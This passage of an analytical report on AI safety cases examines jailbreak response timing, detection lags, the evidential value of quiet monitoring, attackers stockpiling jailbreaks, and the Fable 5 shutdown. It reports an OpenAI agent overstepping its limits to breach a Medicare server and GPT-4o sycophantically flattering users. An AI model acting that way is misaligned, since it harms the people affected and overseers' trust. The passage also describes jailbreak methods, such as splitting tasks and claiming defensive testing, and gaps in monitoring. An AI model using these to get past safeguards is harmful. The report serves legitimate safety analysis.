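| Unguarded assistant | 60 | 0.40 |
| Guarded assistant | 150 | 0.05 |

The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.03 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.38 for the unguarded one. The printed equation would give 0.05 − 0.40, or −0.35, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant prevents attacks.

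The uplift in this example also depends heavily on guesses about how long people would persist. If 10% of novices, rather than 5%, would persist for 150 days, the uplift rises from 0.03 to 0.08 with the same safeguards. The developer gets such figures by surveying experts, because red teams can't measure how long a terrorist would keep trying.

### Three months against one

Clymer and colleagues then simulate a sudden failure to see whether responding within one month is fast enough. Novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless, and every novice continues from where he is, now progressing as quickly as he would with the unguarded assistant. Across many runs, the risk begins to climb quickly and crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer responds within one month, so it has time to restrict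 access even if it can't repair the safeguards.

This conclusion depends on when the month begins. In the main claim about response, the month begins when the developer identifies that the risk is rising. In a footnote to that claim, the month is the time needed to notice the problem and reduce the risk. But the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, whether or not anybody has noticed it.

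If the month starts at identification, detection can take at most two months. If it takes two and a half, the developer finishes responding after three and a half months, about two weeks after the risk crossed the limit. If the month includes detection, the developer has already missed its deadline before it starts to respond. With that lag, the argument fails on either reading, even though the safeguards and the response plan haven't changed.

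Continued testing is meant to keep the lag short. The safety case requires a red team that is more competent on average than individual novices and has at least the same resources, so the team should find most jailbreaks early. It is less likely to find one that a small group keeps secret, and some attackers may hold back until they are ready.

The three-month figure also comes from example parameters, not a measurement. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and describe the one-month response as arbitrary. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. If news of the jailbreak attracts more novices, the risk will cross the limit sooner.

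Harm can also occur before the risk crosses the limit. The risk rises soon after the jailbreak appears, so an attack could succeed in the second month, while the estimate is still acceptable. Meeting the timing condition keeps the expected harm within the developer's limit, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody gets hurt.

### Harms that take days

Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and leave such cases for future work. Their argument applies to harms that take weeks or months of work with the assistant.

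Anthropic made a similar assumption in 2025 when it introduced stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company expected attackers to need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. It could often repair a weakness in its filters within 1 to 10 days, but a sophisticated attack might require new defences that took weeks to months. Training a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but putting it into service could take days. If Anthropic learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, a responsible officer had to investigate and act within 30 days.

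The company also had evidence that quick repairs work. After it trained its filters on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or 9 to 18 days of a three-month project. That would hinder an attacker who needs steady advice, but not one who can save up questions for those days.

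Anthropic also acknowledged that a novice might get a good plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out over weeks without asking anything more. The harm would still be weeks away, but withdrawing the model would no longer prevent it. *W* ends when such an attacker gets the last answer he needs, which may be on the first day. Anthropic thought this less likely than a long exchange and left it out of its main analysis, but admitted that its assurance was weaker for this case.

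### When there are no safeguards yet

All of this evidence concerns models that their developers believed to be capable and had already safeguarded. Some things change when a developer relies instead on the claim that its model lacks the capability.

In the uplift model, a developer without safeguards cannot rely on the delay *J*(*k*). It argues instead that *p*₁ is close to *p*₀, meaning that even the unguarded model gives a novice little help. If users find better methods, *p*₁ rises and no safeguards slow them down. The window may also open earlier than anyone expects. If the elicitation gap at release already puts the model past the danger threshold, the detection lag starts on the day of release.

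The developer also has to rely on repeated capability tests instead of a red team that looks for jailbreaks. The staged plan for the version that scored 72 stopped at 76, four points below the danger mark. If the score rises 1 point a month, it takes four months to cover that distance. A developer that tests every three months may not notice that the score has passed 76 until almost three months later, and another month for verification and response would use up almost all of that time. Monthly tests would leave about two months to spare, although a sudden jump of four points would leave no time to respond.

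Frequent tests can still miss a dangerous ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how gaps in testing delay the discovery that AI systems have crossed a threshold. They assume that evaluators can rank their tests by the level of danger each one detects, and that a system fails every test above its true level. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level above the threshold, the chance of detecting the crossing is

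1 − *e*^(−*r* × *x*)

Here *x* is how far the model has gone past the threshold and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. For the hypothetical developer, a sensitivity of 0.2 per point means the model must be about 3.5 points past the threshold before the tests have an even chance of revealing it, which takes three and a half months at 1 point a month. With a sensitivity of 1 per point, it takes about three weeks. If the developer has no tests for levels between 80 and 85, it will learn nothing for at least five months.

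Bova and colleagues considered successive AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to one model whose users keep improving their methods. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers, which limits the lag. The hypothetical developer could also set its alarm well below the danger mark, so that any growth in ability during the lag would use up margin before it caused harm. But the margin would have to be wide enough to cover that growth, and the developer had hoped to avoid needing a wide margin.

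Verification may take longer as well. Staff can confirm a jailbreak by repeating it and reading the answer, but to confirm that a model has become dangerous, they must show that it would really help someone cause harm. For hacking, this may take hours, because staff can run an attack on an isolated network and see whether it works. For biology, it may require a laboratory trial as slow as Anthropic's. A developer that waits for certainty could use most of its window on *V*.

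The response is quick if the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or move everyone to an older one. If it wants to keep the model available, it needs filters, and building good ones from scratch can take weeks or months. The hypothetical developer could shorten *M* by building and testing the filters before release and leaving them switched off. It would still have done most of the work required for a safeguards case, but users would have fewer requests wrongly blocked while the inability claim held.

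### How long developers have taken

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the delays in practice, though in two of them it is unknown when the trouble began.

| Case | Onset | Detection | Action | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | 29 April |
| AI-run espionage campaign | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Account bans over ten days | November 2025 |
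| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | Warning email on 10 September | By 24 September |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Unknown | Unknown | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |

The fastest response was to a fault that anyone could see. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of flattery, including support for delusions.

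OpenAI could have avoided the problem. Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because test scores looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. It had no specific test for flattery. The case is favourable evidence about *M* because OpenAI had an older version ready. It provides little evidence about *L* for misuse, because the users who noticed the flattery had no reason to hide it.

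The espionage campaign is closer to the harm people fear from dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate and told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them.

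In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and in another it spent two to six hours extracting data. Monitoring therefore had hours to protect the first victims and came too late for them, but it may have protected other targets. Whether the developer met the timing condition depends on whether the unacceptable event is a single break-in or a campaign against 30 organisations. Developers should define the event before release, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose the definition under which they succeeded.

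Criminals can work just as fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Within hours of first gaining access to one software company, they were stealing data in bulk. They used a single stolen token to take full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole AI keys, which let software use a model on the owner's account, and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack more organisations.

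Those three weeks are long enough for many three-hour breaches, but they don't measure Anthropic's detection lag, because it is unknown when the theft began or when Anthropic noticed it. A stolen key also makes detection harder, since the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

The Medicare case has the fullest timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports it from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent made a government server carry out its instructions and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

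The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

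OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologises for the company's handling of the incident, places it in internal training and evaluation, so it wasn't a failure to monitor a released model. But OpenAI had records of the agent's actions all along, so the case shows how long evidence can sit in a developer's own files. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a 54-day lag would have used up nearly all of the two months available for detection.

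OpenAI's live monitoring has since been much faster, taking 15 minutes to detect the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September. The difference suggests that developers can greatly shorten *L* by checking activity as it happens. Live monitoring does less to shorten *V* and *M* when somebody else has to act. Only Services Australia could repair its server, and it couldn't start until OpenAI told it about the weakness.

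None of the four cases measures how long a developer takes to discover that an inability claim has become false. The espionage campaign comes closest. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would develop but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale, which it learned from an attack that had already succeeded against several targets.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

Laws and codes now limit how long developers may keep some incidents to themselves:

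| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
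| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's law covers a narrow set of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it would probably not cover a breach like the one in Australia.

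Such deadlines can let others respond sooner. If a five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email. But each deadline runs from when the developer knows of or suspects an incident, so none limits the time taken to detect one, which was the longest delay in that case. A developer that looks less carefully will also have fewer incidents to report. The Code's separate duty to monitor models after release partly makes up for this.

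The deadlines also apply to incidents, and a new technique that raises a model's score from 72 to 81 in a laboratory may not count as one, because it may harm nobody at first. But a developer relying on an inability claim most needs to act when such a technique appears.

### What data would settle the question

Developers could replace much of this guesswork by publishing, for each confirmed case of serious misuse, the dates of the first harmful request, the first alert, the confirmation, the measure that stopped it and any known harm. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. If it published the delays for those accounts, including the median and the slowest tenth, outsiders could estimate *L*, *V* and *M* for one important type of misuse.

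Such records would leave out everyone the developer never caught. To correct for this, the developer could pay trusted people to imitate misuse at times its monitoring staff don't know, then measure how many of them the staff catch and how quickly. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, and making those drills unannounced would test detection too.

For inability claims, it would be useful to know how long after a new elicitation method is first used the developer discovers how much it raises a model's scores. Researchers could begin with older models that are no longer dangerous by today's standards. For each technique that later raised those models' scores, they could compare the date of its earliest known use with the date the developer measured the gain. This would also show how often scores jump by several points at once, which matters more for a thin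 margin than the average monthly gain.

The window for responding is the hardest part to measure. For hacking, records of real attacks suggest that it can be a few hours. For biological weapons, developers have to rely on expert estimates and on trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work. Those trials should record when participants stop needing the model as well as when they finish. If novices needed its help for at least two months, and 19 out of 20 drills produced an effective response within six weeks, the hypothetical developer would have reasonable grounds for its smaller allowance. But if novices needed the model only for an afternoon, a response that took a day would be too late.

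## Whether an absence of warning signs is evidence of safety

A response plan starts with a signal, but in most months a developer that released a model on the claim that it can't give dangerous help will find no confirmed case of such help. This absence supports the claim only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a signal by then, though the developer may take it as proof that its safety margin was wide enough.

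### What a silent month is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. The hypothetical developer has released the version that scored 72 and thinks there is a 20% chance that users can already get dangerous help from it. If they can, the developer expects 0.5 serious misuse attempts a month, and its monitoring catches 40% of them. If they can't, there is nothing to catch. The example ignores false alarms.

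A dangerous model would then produce 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 detected attempts a month on average. If attempts are independent of one another and the average stays constant, the chance of a month with no detections is *e*^(−0.2), or about 82%. A harmless model is silent every month. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that the model is dangerous after one silent month:

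(0.2 × 0.82) / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.164 / 0.964 ≈ 17%

Over twelve months the expected number of detections is 2.4, so a dangerous model has a chance of *e*^(−2.4), or about 9%, of staying silent throughout:

(0.2 × 0.09) / (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.018 / 0.818 ≈ 2%

The developer therefore learns very little from one quiet month but a lot from a quiet year, provided monitoring consistently catches 40% of attempts. If it catches only 10%, twelve quiet months lower the 20% figure only to about 12%. If it catches none, the figure stays at 20% no matter how many quiet months pass.

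The developer also takes a risk to get this evidence. Even if it withdraws the model at the first detection, it should expect about 0.45 serious attempts over the year, a figure that allows for the chance that the model is harmless. If twelve months pass without a detection and the model is in fact dangerous, about 3.6 attempts will probably have gone unnoticed.

Philosophers disagree about how much such reasoning can show. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, argues that an absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence of absence, because the likelihoods involved typically lack an objective basis. The fall to 2% is therefore only as objective as the 40% it is based on. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that geologists studying the distant past use missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. He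 defends this as a way to start investigating related assumptions. A developer could likewise treat a quarter without warning signs as a reason to check whether its monitors work.

### The rule of three

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report that an operation has never caused a certain complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability be taken as 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events, (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The earlier figure of 40 successful drills in a row came from the same rule, since 3/40 is 7.5%.

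Suppose the developer's staff review 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and find none in which the model gave dangerous help. They can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. But if people use the model for 100 million sessions a month, up to 10,000 of those could still be dangerous. If reviewers recognise only 40% of the dangerous sessions they read, the limit rises to 25,000. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

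The rule gives an upper limit, usually well above the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends using all the available information. If the hypothetical developer had used an upper limit for *q* (the chance that harm comes first) instead of its average, it might have paid for tests that weren't worth their cost.

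### Rare failures and frequent ones

Aircraft engineers faced an extreme version of this problem. Regulators wanted critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why nobody could demonstrate this by running the software. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees no failure for a time *t*₀, the chance of no failure for a further time *t* is

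*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Without strong earlier evidence that a system is reliable, 1,000 hours of operation without failure give only a 50% chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires observing a billion first, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years. Strong earlier evidence can reduce the observation time needed, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence and not from the hours without failure.

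A popular AI model can accumulate a billion hours of use in weeks, but most of those hours are irrelevant to whether it is dangerous. A request for a recipe doesn't test whether the model can guide an attack on a water utility. Only the time that skilled people spend attempting such attacks with its help is relevant, and there may be very little of it.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depended more on whether the system judging the results was trustworthy. For an AI developer, that system is the monitor. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system being assessed and the evidence.

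For similar reasons, a developer's record with earlier models is weak evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer had correctly claimed that each of five earlier models lacked a dangerous capability, the chance of being right about the next one would be 6/7, or about 86%. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones.

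Monitoring is much better at finding frequent faults than rare ones. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, and reviewers can recognise it, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly contain it. If it affects one in ten million, the same sample has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so each further improvement takes longer. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI noticed within days, was frequent and visible to ordinary users. A month without warning signs is good evidence that a model has no fault of that kind, but poor evidence that no skilled group is misusing it.

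### Prior confidence and a cautious start

Research on self-driving vehicles gives a more favourable result. By the usual calculation, these vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as the average American driver. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) therefore considers a smaller claim, that the vehicles will have no mishap over a limited amount of further use.

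Their method starts with the confidence, from testing and design work, that the system has no dangerous fault at all. For the remaining probability, they assume the least favourable case, a fault rare enough to have escaped notice so far but frequent enough to cause trouble soon. The answer then depends on how much further use the maker wants, relative to past use. If the maker starts with 90% confidence and has seen no mishaps, it can be about 94% confident of none over five times as much further use. The prior confidence needed for other cases is:

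| Further use, as a multiple of past use | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The hypothetical developer, which is 80% confident that its model is harmless, could start with 200 users for two months. If nothing goes wrong in those 400 user-months, it can be about 90% confident that nothing will go wrong in the next 1,200, such as 600 users for two months. If nothing goes wrong then either, it can extend use again. This supports the third view, that monitoring can justify wider access in stages.

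However, a 10% chance of a mishap is far too high if the mishap could kill thousands of people. For 99% confidence, even extending use by a fifth of past use requires 86% confidence at the start, which this developer doesn't have. The last row of the table shows that quiet use adds almost nothing to prior confidence if the developer wants to expand a hundredfold. For the most serious harms, the evidence has to come mainly from tests before release.

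The calculation also requires that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety. The first 200 users of an AI model may be similarly unrepresentative, and later users will have better elicitation methods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer work that applies evidence from before a change to the changed system, assuming the change is an improvement. This is little help with an inability claim, because better elicitation makes the model more dangerous.

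### Why adversaries break the assumption of independence

Both calculations treat each period of use as a new test, unaffected by earlier ones. That is roughly reasonable for mechanical faults, but attackers choose when and how to act. A group that escaped notice in January will probably escape it in February by the same means. Attackers also learn from one another's bans, and several groups may hold back for the same reason. Twelve months without warning signs may therefore be little more evidence of safety than one month.

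Suppose, in the invented example, that there is an even chance that any attackers able to exploit a dangerous model are waiting or completely invisible to the monitors. The 20% then splits into 10% for danger that monitoring could reveal and 10% for danger that it could not. After twelve silent months the first part has shrunk by a factor of about 11, but the second hasn't changed:

(0.1 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8) ≈ 12%

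The figure will never fall below 11%, however long the silence continues.

According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), when an assessor doubts that software tests are independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. A system with a low but real failure rate should eventually fail, so an extremely long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that confidence cannot fall in this way if the system may have no faults at all. Inability claims usually fit this second case, because a model that lacks an ability would show no sign of it however long it was monitored.

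An absence of warning signs can become worthless as evidence of safety, but it shouldn't by itself make a developer more worried. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates the mistake of treating such an absence as a sign of danger with testimony that Earl Warren, later governor of California, gave to Congress in February 1942.

Warren called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that saboteurs were timing an attack. But a population without saboteurs is at least as likely to be quiet as one with saboteurs who might be waiting, so the lack of sabotage could not be evidence of a plot.

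### Attackers who wait for a stronger model

It can still be rational for an attacker to wait before using a jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, published in July 2026, models the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it for a later model that could do more for the attacker. Using it now makes it easier for the developer to discover and block. If the attacker waits, someone else may find it first, or it may not work on the new model.

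Let Δ be the number of months he waits, *h* the method's half-life (the time after which an unused method has a 50% chance of still working) and *τ* the time in which the capabilities of AI models double. The chance that the method still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/*h*). Each doubling of capability is assumed to add the same amount to his gain, so a working method is worth 1 + Δ/*τ* times what it is worth today. The expected value of waiting is the product:

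*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

Waiting slightly longer costs him a fraction ln 2/*h* of this value per month and gains him a fraction 1/(*τ* + Δ). The best delay is where the two are equal:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

If the result is negative, he should act at once. The essay takes a doubling time of 4.3 months from the evaluation organisation METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete. With an illustrative half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. By then the method has a 47% chance of working, but it is worth about four times as much if it does.

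All twelve months without warning signs in the invented example would fall within that delay. If every capable attacker reasoned this way, a dangerous model would produce as few warning signs as a harmless one that year, so the developer's estimate should stay at 20%.

The essay is mainly about safeguards on models that can already do harm, but it defines a jailbreak broadly enough to include scaffolding that gets more harmful work out of a model, so part of the argument also applies to elicitation. A group with an unusually good elicitation method might save it for the next model. People would be spared harm from the current model, but the developer would underestimate the elicitation gap and might leave too small a margin for the next one.

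Nobody has measured the half-life, so the 13-month figure is not a forecast. If the half-life is below about 3 months, attackers gain nothing by waiting. If it is five years, the estimated median the essay cites for unknown software flaws, the best delay is almost seven years. The essay acknowledges that an attacker's gains may level off or grow faster than it assumes. It also assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering attacks, and that attackers plan strategically. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling methods, but gives no direct evidence.

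The essay also leaves out a distinction made in an older model. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) distinguishes a method's stealth, the chance that it survives if its owner uses it, from its persistence, the chance that it survives unused. High persistence favours waiting, while high stealth favours early use because the owner can probably use the method again. The paper cites an average duration of 312 days for attacks that exploit previously unknown software flaws, which suggests that some attackers can use a method for a long time without losing it.

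When an attacker uses a method also depends on what he wants. Axelrod and Iliev find that he should use it as soon and for as long as possible if the stakes are constant, as they may be for a terrorist or a thief selling card details. He may also value gains less the later they come, and discounting them by 10% a year would shorten the 13 months to about 11. But a state preparing for a conflict has good reason to wait, and Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when little is at stake.

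Some evidence suggests that attackers delay for more ordinary reasons. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, found that criminals who attack the internet at large generally put off new attacks until they expect them to be worth the effort. Such attackers might ignore a newly dangerous model for a while because their old methods still work.

### What monitoring does not see

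Even attackers who act at once may do so where the developer isn't looking. *Missing data as data* compares two cities where residents were asked about burglaries and none reported any. In the first city 99% of residents answered, and in the second only 10% did, so the first gives much better grounds for thinking that burglary is rare. The difference is larger still for an AI developer, because attackers can choose to act where nobody checks.

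A developer can't look for warning signs in records it hasn't kept. Anthropic normally deletes requests to its most capable models after 30 days, so if it took 54 days to find a breach, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, it would no longer have the evidence. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has announced a system that checks for misuse without keeping customers' prompts or the model's answers. Such a system may catch what its filters recognise at the time, but staff can't search old requests when they learn of a new kind of attack.

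Attackers also split their work between different companies' models, so each company may see only a part that looks harmless. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts whose users researched phishing tools they wanted to run on a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly finding actors who used several models. A developer sees nothing if someone copies its model's parameters and runs the model on their own computers.

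Finally, the harm may first appear outside the developer's systems, such as on a victim's network or in a hospital. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Google's Gemini models and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. A developer without such a business has to rely on victims and investigators to report what they find, and they may not know which model an attacker used.

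These gaps lower the catch rate in the invented example. If the monitors can read the traffic for only 60% of serious attempts and catch 40% of those, the overall catch rate is 24%. After twelve months without warning signs, the chance that the model is dangerous is then about 6%, instead of 2%.

### Measuring the catch rate

Unannounced drills can give a direct but partial measure of how often staff catch real attempts. If staff caught 40 out of 100 imitation attempts, the true detection rate would probably be between 30% and 50%, and the chance of danger after twelve months without a warning sign would be between about 1% and 4%.

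When a margin is thin, only highly skilled users may be able to get a model past the danger mark, so the people running the drills need to be as careful as those users. If monitors catch 70% of careless attempts and 10% of careful ones, the developer should use the 10% figure, which leaves a 12% chance of danger after a year without warning signs. The drills should also cover customers whose data the developer doesn't keep, and tasks that people split between several companies.

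Companies could estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing their lists of those they have caught. Axios reports that OpenAI had already disrupted one actor that Anthropic later flagged. Suppose one company has caught 40 groups that used both companies' models, another has caught 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first company caught 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If its 40 groups are also 40% of the total, there are about 100 such groups. Biologists use the same method to count fish. It works only if being caught by one company doesn't make a group more likely to be caught by the other. If both companies mainly catch careless groups, the true total is higher than the estimate.

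Drills cannot measure how often real attackers would try, which was 0.5 times a month in the example. Investigators of real attacks could help estimate this by recording which AI models the attackers used. To test whether attackers save their methods for later, developers could take each method that appears soon after a launch and try it on their older models. If it would have worked on those too, the attacker may have been saving it or may have only just found it. Records seized from attackers could show which.

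The most direct test would be for the developer to take attacks that investigators had discovered without its help and traced to its model, and check how many its monitors had already flagged. Flagging 8 out of 20 would support the 40% detection rate in the example, but if the monitors had flagged only 2, a year without alerts should reassure the developer very little.

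## Whether a release and its effects can be undone

The hypothetical developer can undo only part of a release, even if its monitors raise an alarm and its staff believe it. It may be able to stop people from using the model, but recovering copies of the model, or of its abilities, that other people now hold will be harder. It can't take back what users have already learned or made, such as a working attack tool.

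### Fable 5 goes offline

A developer can quickly cut off access to a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it had released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic already knew that the model was dangerous without its filters, so the case concerns safeguards rather than a claim that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way past the filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the treasury secretary. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials.

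On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to do so, according to a source there, but Anthropic kept the model online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's older models kept running.

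The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called this a global kill switch. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he thought the order had a plausible basis in export law, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, since its parameters never leave the developer's servers. The shutdown worked because the parameters stayed on those servers, which left ordinary users with no copy of the model to fall back on.

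Anthropic withdrew the models less than five hours after receiving the order, but the company and the government took more than two weeks to review the evidence and work out what the warning meant. Because the government acted before that review, users lost both models for nearly three weeks over a finding that Anthropic considered minor. If the government had waited, the models would have stayed online during the review, even if the finding had been as serious as officials feared.

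### Two readings of the same evidence

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and turned the output into scripts that test the repairs through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and thinks no developer could block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

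A script that tests a repair usually has to try to trigger the flaw, so the same output can look like quality control or an attack. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

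Anthropic gave other models the same work to check how much the jailbreak added. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter.

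The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was less impressed with the safeguards, pointing out in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had got past the restriction almost at once. Both views can be right, since a filter can fail to block something it was meant to block without giving an attacker much help. But the public had little evidence to go on. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and the government did not explain its concern in its letter.

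Officials also had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to fears that an organisation with ties to China had accessed Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export limits but wanted clear rules and consistent standards for imposing them.

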